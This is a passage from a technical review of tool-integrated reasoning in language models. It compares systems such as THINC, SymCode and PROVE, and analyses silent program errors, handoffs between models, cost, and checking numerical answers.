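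According to the same prompt, each program starts with an empty memory, so the model has to copy earlier results into the next program. The interpreter calculated those results, so the model isn't doing arithmetic in text. This addresses the second complaint, but the model can still miscopy the numbers.

To train the system, the researchers had Qwen3.5-27B solve problems in this format. They kept 12,200 solutions that were correct, contained at least three programs, none of which crashed, and used less than half their tokens on the opening plan. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these solutions, then trained them with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

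### Whether the format explains THINC's scores

The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition problems, with 95% confidence intervals. Every model could use up to 32,000 tokens per answer.

| Model | Interpreter | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the starting model | No | 65.0 ± 5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, prompted to use Python | Yes | 62.6 ± 5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, the source of the training solutions | Yes | 64.7 ± 4.7 |
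| ASTER-4B | Yes | 73.8 ± 4.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | No | 75.2 ± 5.1 |
| THINC-4B | Yes | 78.1 ± 4.4 |

Hwang and colleagues stress that THINC-4B outscores Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, which is almost 60 times as large. The intervals overlap, so the 2.9-point lead could be due to chance. The larger model also had no interpreter, and the token limit may have cut off some of its longer answers. A 4-billion-parameter model coming this close is still impressive, but the comparison does not separate the effects of the interpreter, the training and the format.

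ASTER-4B is a better test of the format because it has the same starting model as THINC-4B and similar training, but mixes text with code throughout. THINC-4B scored about 4 points higher, with fewer programs per problem (6.1 compared with 11.1) and shorter answers (13,500 tokens compared with 15,400). Most of the lead comes from AIME 2024 and AIME 2026, which have 30 problems each. The lead is about one point on two of the other three sets. ASTER also comes from another team, and is not a version of THINC trained on the same problems with the text left in. The result modestly favours separating the roles.

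Training contributed much more than the instruction to use Python, which slightly lowered the starting model's score and also lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's. Fine-tuning on the new format alone left THINC-4B at 48.1%, and reinforcement learning added the other 30 points. The comparison doesn't include the starting model after the same reinforcement learning in text alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from running code. On graduate-level science questions, THINC-4B scored 66.5% and the starting model 66.3%, so the benefit may not extend beyond mathematics.

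Hwang and colleagues also checked whether the final answer appeared in the output of any program. It did in 99.2% of THINC-4B's solutions, compared with 88.4% for ReTool, another system with an interpreter, and 74.3% for rStar2-Agent. These figures don't show how often a program found the answer, because a program that only confirms a guess may print it too.

Although THINC can't write about an error in text after a crash, it still solved roughly two thirds of the problems when its first program failed, compared with 52.1% for ASTER and 39.1% for rStar2-Agent. THINC is more accurate overall, but its accuracy also fell less in these cases, by at most 14 points from its overall score, while the other two fell by about 22 each.

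THINC-4B writes an average of 349 lines of code per problem. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that writing code disturbs a model's reasoning, at least for a model with this much training.

### How developers train models to use code

Developers of leading models have also built code execution into the models' reasoning. Li and colleagues list scores of 98.7% for OpenAI's o3 and 99.5% for o4-mini on AIME 2025 with tools, but note that OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained them. DeepSeek has published more, including one of the prompts behind its training data, which appears in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on a predecessor of the V4 models. The prompt instructs the model to call Python early, allows up to 20 executions and tells it to "prefer code execution over language-based reasoning whenever possible".

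DeepSeek used this prompt to obtain a first set of solutions that combined reasoning with tools, so the prompt doesn't show how often the finished model runs code. The company then used reinforcement learning to train the model on about 85,000 tasks involving tools. Only 5,908 of them, or 7%, used a code interpreter for problems in mathematics, logic and data science. Most of the others involved searching the web or repairing software.

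The report also describes a problem with R1, which discarded its reasoning when the next message arrived, so when it used tools it had to reason through the whole problem again for each call. V3.2 keeps its reasoning until the user writes again.

DeepSeek's V3.2-Speciale variant reached the gold-medal standard on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad without using tools. Olympiad problems ask for proofs and need little arithmetic, so this result is weak evidence of how well a model could do financial calculations without tools.

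### What a handoff loses

A two-model system discards reasoning by design, since the code model gets the finished path but not the work behind it. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make a theoretical argument against such handoffs. Let *Y* be the right answer, *X* everything in a single model's context, and *M* the message that one model passes to another. Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Since the first model produces *M* from *X*, a standard theorem gives

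*I*(*Y*; *X*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*).

A model that uses its context perfectly can therefore do at least as well as any model that sees only the message.

This harms a reasoner paired with a code model less than it seems. In a well-posed numerical problem, the question alone determines the answer. If the code model receives the question along with the path, the two sides of the inequality are equal. The handoff then loses no information in this sense, though it does lose work, such as the reasons for choosing a formula or the approaches that the reasoner tried and rejected. The code model may have to repeat that work to notice a mistake in the plan, much as R1 had to start again after each tool call.

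Real models also don't use their context perfectly. Tran and Kiela note that a short message can be easier for a model to use than a context that is long or full of irrelevant material.

One experiment compared single models with several multi-agent designs on questions that required combining several facts, giving each system the same number of reasoning tokens. At every budget above 100 tokens, the single model was the best system or statistically tied with the best. With 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0%, compared with 37.6% for a planner followed by a series of workers. With only 100 tokens, the planner and workers averaged 36.4%, compared with 29.0% for the single model.

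This is the closest available comparison at equal compute, but the same model filled every role and no system ran code. No study appears to compare a two-model system with tool-integrated reasoning on numerical problems at equal compute. For the financial experiment, such a test would let R1 alternate between text and code on the Hard problems, with a budget of about 3,600 tokens per problem, which is probably what R1 and Claude used together.

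### Cost and delay

Results from other tasks differ on which design is cheaper. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compares a single agent with a planner-executor pair that uses the same model and tools. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pair completed slightly more tasks overall, and its largest gain was 6.8 points, on a platform where tasks often have many dependent steps. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, the pair did worse than the single agent on one platform. The single agent was consistently more cost-efficient.

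On the robot tasks in *RobotUse* (2026), a system with separate roles used 597,000 tokens and cost $0.51 per attempt, while a single agent used 2.9 million tokens and cost $1.22. The system with separate roles succeeded in 54 of 120 attempts and the single agent in 49, too small a difference to rank them.

The single agent probably cost more because it did everything in one conversation, and each call to the model includes the whole conversation so far. If each of *k* steps adds *s* tokens, the total input is about ½*s*·*k*², so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples it. Separating the roles keeps each conversation short. But it would save little on a financial question that needs only one or two programs, and a second model has to read the question again.

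Running the code takes little time. In the rStar2-Agent training system, each call took 0.3 seconds on average, so six calls would add less than two seconds. Generating THINC's 13,500 tokens would take more than two minutes at 100 tokens per second. The delay therefore depends mainly on how much the models write. A two-model system must complete the path before it starts writing the program, but then runs the program only once.

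### Checking an answer afterwards

A one-way handoff leaves a simple record of the question, the path, one program and its output. An auditor can compare the program with the path and rerun the program to get the same answer.

A model that works in a loop produces several programs with text between them, and its final answer may not come from any of the programs. If the interpreter keeps variables between programs, a reviewer also has to run them all in the original order. THINC's answers nearly always appear in a program's output, but a reviewer has to read hundreds of lines of code and has only a short plan to compare them with.

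A single model could avoid much of this by exploring freely and then writing one final program that calculates the answer from the figures in the question. If the system took that program's output as the answer, the model could no longer replace it with a different one, and the auditor would have only one program to check.

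## Programs that run and return a wrong number

Python stops with an error when it cannot carry out an instruction, such as dividing by zero. Otherwise it prints a number, and the output doesn't show whether the program answered the right question. If the number is wrong, an auditor who reruns the program gets the same wrong number. These silent failures are the main weakness of any system that takes a program's output as its answer.

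### One problem and four failures

*INC-Math* (Xiong, Han and colleagues, 2024) includes an example problem about Diana, who has $20,000 to invest for four years. She can get 6% simple interest or 7% compounded quarterly. The question is how much more the better investment pays, to the nearest dollar.

With simple interest she ends up with 20,000 × (1 + 4 × 0.06) = $24,800. Quarterly compounding adds 1.75% in each of 16 quarters and gives $26,398.59. The difference is $1,599, and a correct program is short:

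```python
simple = 20000 * (1 + 4 * 0.06)
compound = 20000 * (1 + 0.07 / 4) ** 16
print(round(compound - simple))
```

Each failure in the table changes one detail. All four programs run without an error.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Output | Can a code model that follows the path strictly repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan error | The path compounds the 7% once a year | 1416 | No |
| Wrong input | The path gives 7% as the rate for both investments | 799 | Only if it takes its figures from the question |
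| Translation error | The path is right, but the program compounds for 4 quarters, not 16 | −3363 | Yes, by comparing its program with the path |
| Rounding | The program rounds the growth factor to 1.32 | 1600 | Yes, if it rounds only at the end |

The code model could detect the error in the plan because the question contains the word "quarterly", but it would have to depart from the plan to fix it.

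Some translation errors stop the program. If the code model writes the power as `^`, as in a spreadsheet, Python reports an error because the symbol has a different meaning there. The program with 4 quarters runs, but its negative result shows that something is wrong, since the better investment can't pay less. If the code model had used the absolute difference, the program would have returned a plausible 3363.

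Whether the rounding error matters depends on the grading. The answer of 1600 is off by less than 0.1%, so it would fall within the 0.2% margin used for the financial problems but fail an exact comparison. Python's rounding of decimal fractions doesn't affect Diana's answer, but it makes 0.1 + 0.2 unequal to 0.3, so a program that tests whether two amounts are equal can take the wrong branch without raising an error.

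### Programs without the right mathematics

*Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics* (Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow, 2025) examines what programs do as well as whether their answers are correct. Five models wrote Python programs for the harder grade-school problems in the ASDiv dataset, and three of them also wrote programs for MATH-500. The researchers call a program grounded if it applies a mathematical rule, such as Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor.

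They sorted programs into six categories. The first three in the table count as grounded. Each figure is the percentage of programs in that category that gave the right answer.

| Category | What the program does | GPT-4o-mini, ASDiv | Llama 3.1 8B, ASDiv | GPT-4o-mini, MATH-500 | StarCoder2, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Calls a library function | 90.5 | 35.7 | 56.5 | 10.0 |
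| Primitive | Uses basic operations, for simple problems | 96.5 | 48.1 | 59.2 | 17.1 |
| From scratch | Rebuilds a library function | 86.3 | 37.5 | 48.7 | 0.0 |
| Brute force | Tries every possible value | 77.7 | 53.7 | 48.6 | 25.0 |
| Disorganized | Combines steps that don't fit together | 93.7 | 33.3 | 64.2 | 8.3 |
| No logic | Returns a number without calculating it | 85.7 | 57.5 | 56.8 | 46.1 |

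On ASDiv, 43% of Llama 3.1's programs were ungrounded, compared with 29% for StarCoder2 (an open coding model), 26% for GPT-4, 14% for GPT-4o-mini and 7% for Qwen2.5 7B. On MATH-500, the number of conceptual programs halved, and brute-force and no-logic programs doubled. The version published in July 2025, *Evaluating Intermediate Reasoning of Code-Assisted Large Language Models for Mathematics*, describes the distinction as one of logical soundness and again reports fewer sound programs on harder problems.

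These rates are approximate because a small classifier assigned the categories from the structure of the code, such as the number of loops and function calls. It agreed with human labels on 81% of the programs held back for testing. It was particularly bad at recognizing disorganized programs. Of the 16 GPT-4o-mini programs on ASDiv that it labeled disorganized, 14 belonged in other categories.

A grounded program can still be wrong. Of the 20 conceptual programs by Llama 3.1 and StarCoder2 that the researchers examined, 18 used the wrong concept and two copied information from the question incorrectly. Llama 3.1 sometimes wrote code for the greatest common divisor when the question required the least common multiple. Brute force is sometimes acceptable, because trying every value in a finite range can give an exact answer.

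No-logic programs, which state an answer without calculating it, are a bigger problem for a system that relies on execution. An example in the annotation guide sets a variable to 6, with a comment that this is the least common multiple of 3 and 2. Python runs the line, but the model had already worked out the answer. Al-Khalili and colleagues suspect that models remember some of these answers, which would explain why StarCoder2 did best on MATH-500 when its programs calculated nothing. Another possible explanation is that it skipped the calculation mostly on easier problems.

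Calculation errors can still occur when a language model does part of the calculation itself instead of leaving it all to the program. In eight of the 20 primitive programs the researchers examined, Llama 3.1 or StarCoder2 had worked out one step and written only the result into the program, so any mistake in that step carried through to the answer.

### When the reasoner's numbers reach the program

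A written solution gives a code model more numbers to copy. Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on the 1,342 hardest problems in MATH. Its accuracy was 36.6% when it wrote a program directly, 47.6% when it wrote a solution in text and then translated it into code, and 50.6% when it used text alone. Compared with text alone, the translation corrected 158 answers and spoiled 189.

The researchers found that the programs often reused intermediate results from the text, including wrong ones. Some of the 189 programs may have been right, because the automatic grading could reject a correct output in an unexpected format.

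In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) measured this copying in three newer reasoning models on scheduling, logic puzzles and planning how to stack blocks. They prompted each model to leave the solving to the program, but in 85% of 2,000 attempts, the model at least partly solved the problem in its reasoning.

Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 took something from the answer in the reasoning, including 47 that just printed it. When the reasoning was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed its answer was correct, and only one of the 13 that copied part of it was. Of the 84 programs that searched for the answer independently in such cases, 32% were correct. When the reasoning was right, all 26 programs that printed its answer passed the test, so a benchmark score would not reveal the copying.

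Warning the models in the prompt not to solve the problem in their reasoning reduced this behavior by only about a quarter. Amonkar and colleagues removed 97% of the text in which the models solved the problem by replacing names, times and durations with placeholders such as T1 and D1. The program received the real values only when it ran. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, though the confidence interval includes zero.

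For Diana's problem, the reasoner would see labels in place of the values for the deposit, the term and the two rates, so it could still plan the calculation but would have no figures to miscalculate. The researchers tried this with two models on two scheduling datasets, where values and structure are easy to separate. In a financial report, by contrast, the reasoner may need to see a figure to tell whether it is in thousands or millions.

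### Debugging can only fix errors that Python reports

*SymCode* (Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal, 2025) tries to make programs check themselves. A single model writes one complete program, using SymPy for exact algebra and comments for its reasoning. The program should also contain checks, for example that a length is positive or that a solution satisfies the original equation. In the extended version, SymCode+, the model gets the error message whenever the program crashes or a check fails, and can rewrite the program two or three times.

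The table compares both versions with the best of three text methods, in percent.

| Model | Test | Best text method | SymCode | SymCode+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | MATH-500 | 93.4 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | OlympiadBench | 68.0 | 76.8 | 80.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 51.7 | 61.7 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | MATH-500 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | OlympiadBench | 36.8 | 31.2 | 36.8 |
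| Llama 3.2 90B | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 23.3 | 25.0 | 31.7 |

The largest gain reported in the abstract, 13.6 points, is GPT-5-nano's improvement on OlympiadBench over chain of thought, which scored 63.2%. Its improvement over the best text method was 8.8 points. The published OlympiadBench scores are all multiples of 0.8%, so they probably come from 125 problems, although the paper describes a set of 674. A gain of 13.6 points would then be 17 problems.

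Debugging contributed less than the algebra library, SymPy. On the AIME problems, GPT-5-nano's score fell from 65.0% to 61.7% without debugging, to 58.5% when the researchers also removed the checks, and to 48.3% with ordinary numerical Python instead of SymPy. The 48.3% was slightly below the score for text.

Bagheri Nezhad and colleagues also compared GPT-5-nano's errors on AIME. With the best text method, 41.4% were arithmetic mistakes and 34.5% were faulty logic. The rest were mostly unfinished solutions or invented constraints. With SymCode, 56.2% were misread problems, 31.3% were incorrect uses of library functions and 12.5% were other failures, such as endless loops. (The SymCode percentages fit a total of 16 errors, although it missed 23 of the 60 problems.)

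The researchers describe this as a move from opaque errors to transparent ones. A crash caused by a misused function is transparent, but most of SymCode's errors were misread problems, and a program that solves the wrong problem can still run without crashing. The researchers acknowledge that running without errors proves little if the program's checks are weak. In Diana's problem, a check that compound interest pays more than simple interest would reject −3363 but accept 1416, 799 and 1600.

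Running the program in stages doesn't prevent these errors either. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 problems from GSM-Symbolic. The model scored 96.6% in text, 95.5% with one program per problem, and 95.0% when it wrote a program for each step and saw the result before continuing. The stepwise prompt included an instruction to correct a step if Python returned an error.

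One question in the original wording concerns a man with three pen pals, who each send him two five-page letters a week. He answers each letter with one of the same length and takes six minutes per page, so he writes for three hours a week. The stepwise method answered six hours all eight times, while the other two methods always got it right. Kutakh thinks the model counted both the letters he sent and those he received. The code ran without an error, so the instruction to correct errors never applied. All eight attempts used the same question and settings, so they amount to one failure.

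### Comparing the two answers

The financial experiment disregarded R1's figures because they were imprecise. But a reasoner's own answer is also a second result to compare with the program's. Toh, Ghosal and Poria (2024), in *Not All Votes Count!*, built a method called PROVE on this comparison:

1. A model writes 16 solutions to a problem, each with a plan and a final answer.
2. A second model translates each solution into a Python program.
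3. Python runs the programs, and the system drops every solution whose answer differs from its program's output.
4. The most common remaining answer wins. If no solution is left, all 16 vote.

In one example, the model added $4.20, $9.45 and $1.35 and got $15.10. The program printed 15.00, so the system dropped the model's solution. The right answer was not the most common one at first, but it won the vote after the system dropped solutions with such mismatches.

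Toh and colleagues tested 13 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on eight sets of problems. GPT-4o translated the solutions for MATH-500, and Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, translated those for the other seven sets. PROVE did at least as well as the best ordinary voting method for every model on every set. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Model | GSM8K, best vote | GSM8K, PROVE | MATH-500, best vote | MATH-500, PROVE |
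|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.3 | 59.5 | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.4 | 68.1 | 8.0 | 17.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.5 | 83.2 | 21.2 | 27.0 |
| Phi-3-mini | 92.2 | 93.1 | 54.0 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 93.2 | 62.8 | 65.6 |

The models that gained most were much weaker than the translator, Phi-3-mini. Phi-3-mini solves 92% of GSM8K by voting, so it may have corrected some of Llama 2's faulty plans instead of translating them. When it checked its own solutions, it gained less than a point. Giving Phi-3-mini the question directly would work better than using it to check Llama 2's answers.

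The filter works best against calculation errors. Toh and colleagues examined 50 GSM8K problems that Llama 3.2 1B got wrong both with ordinary voting and with PROVE. Calculation errors made up 20% of the failures under ordinary voting and none under PROVE. With PROVE, the model had misunderstood the problem in 82% of cases and left out a step in the other 18%.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

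A program translated from a faulty plan repeats the fault, so both answers can be wrong in the same way. As before, *p* is the chance of a right plan, *q*ⁿ of correct arithmetic in the text, and *t* of a working program that follows the plan. If these are independent, and the answers match only when both the arithmetic and the translation succeed, the chance that a matching answer is right is

*p*·*t*·*q*ⁿ / (*p*·*t*·*q*ⁿ + (1 − *p*)·*t*·*q*ⁿ) = *p*.

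With the earlier figures (*p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.99, *n* = 10 and *t* = 0.97), matching answers are right 90% of the time, only slightly more often than the program's answers alone (87%). The answers don't match for 12% of the problems.

Toh and colleagues measured how often the two answers match in a sample of 5,000 solutions. The program's output matched 97.3% of the correct solutions but also 33.9% of the wrong ones. A match therefore multiplies the odds that a solution is right by about 2.9, while a mismatch divides them by about 24. If 90% of a model's solutions are right, a match raises that to 96% and a mismatch lowers it to 27%. A mismatch is thus much more informative than a match, though these figures assume that the match rates stay the same for a better model.

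Newer models also repeat their mistakes. In the study by Amonkar and colleagues, when the reasoning was wrong, 37 of the 84 programs that searched independently still printed the same wrong answer. Kutakh reports a problem whose correct answer was 342, but three methods (text, a single program and stepwise programs) all gave about 162 every time, so a vote among them would have chosen the wrong answer.

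A two-model system can flag possible errors by comparing the program's output with the reasoner's final figure. This takes almost no extra computation, since the reasoner usually writes a final figure anyway. The system would still use the program's output as its answer but send mismatches to a person or a stronger model. This doesn't work when the reasoner writes placeholders, because there is no figure to compare.

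### Checking the plan as well as the number

In *ProgCo* (2025), the model writes a separate program to test its answer. If the test fails, the model gets a prompt warning that either the solution or the test may be wrong, and it reviews both. This avoids replacing a right answer because of a bad test, but the same model writes both programs and may misread the question each time.

*ReCode* (2025) uses a language model to judge whether the reasoning is sound and whether the code follows it, which in principle separates plan errors from translation errors. *Scaling Code-Assisted Chain-of-Thoughts and Instructions for Model Reasoning* (2025) includes a prompt for checking only whether the code and the written solution follow the same logic. A program that faithfully carries out Diana's wrong plan, with yearly compounding, should pass that check.

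When the right answer is known, as it is for training data, a system can compare the program's output with it. *The Imitation Game* (2026) requires whole numbers to match exactly and accepts decimals with an error below 1%. That margin allows for rounding, but it can also accept a wrong answer caused by an error in the plan. In the earlier profit problem, adding the two growth rates instead of compounding them changed the answer by less than 1%.
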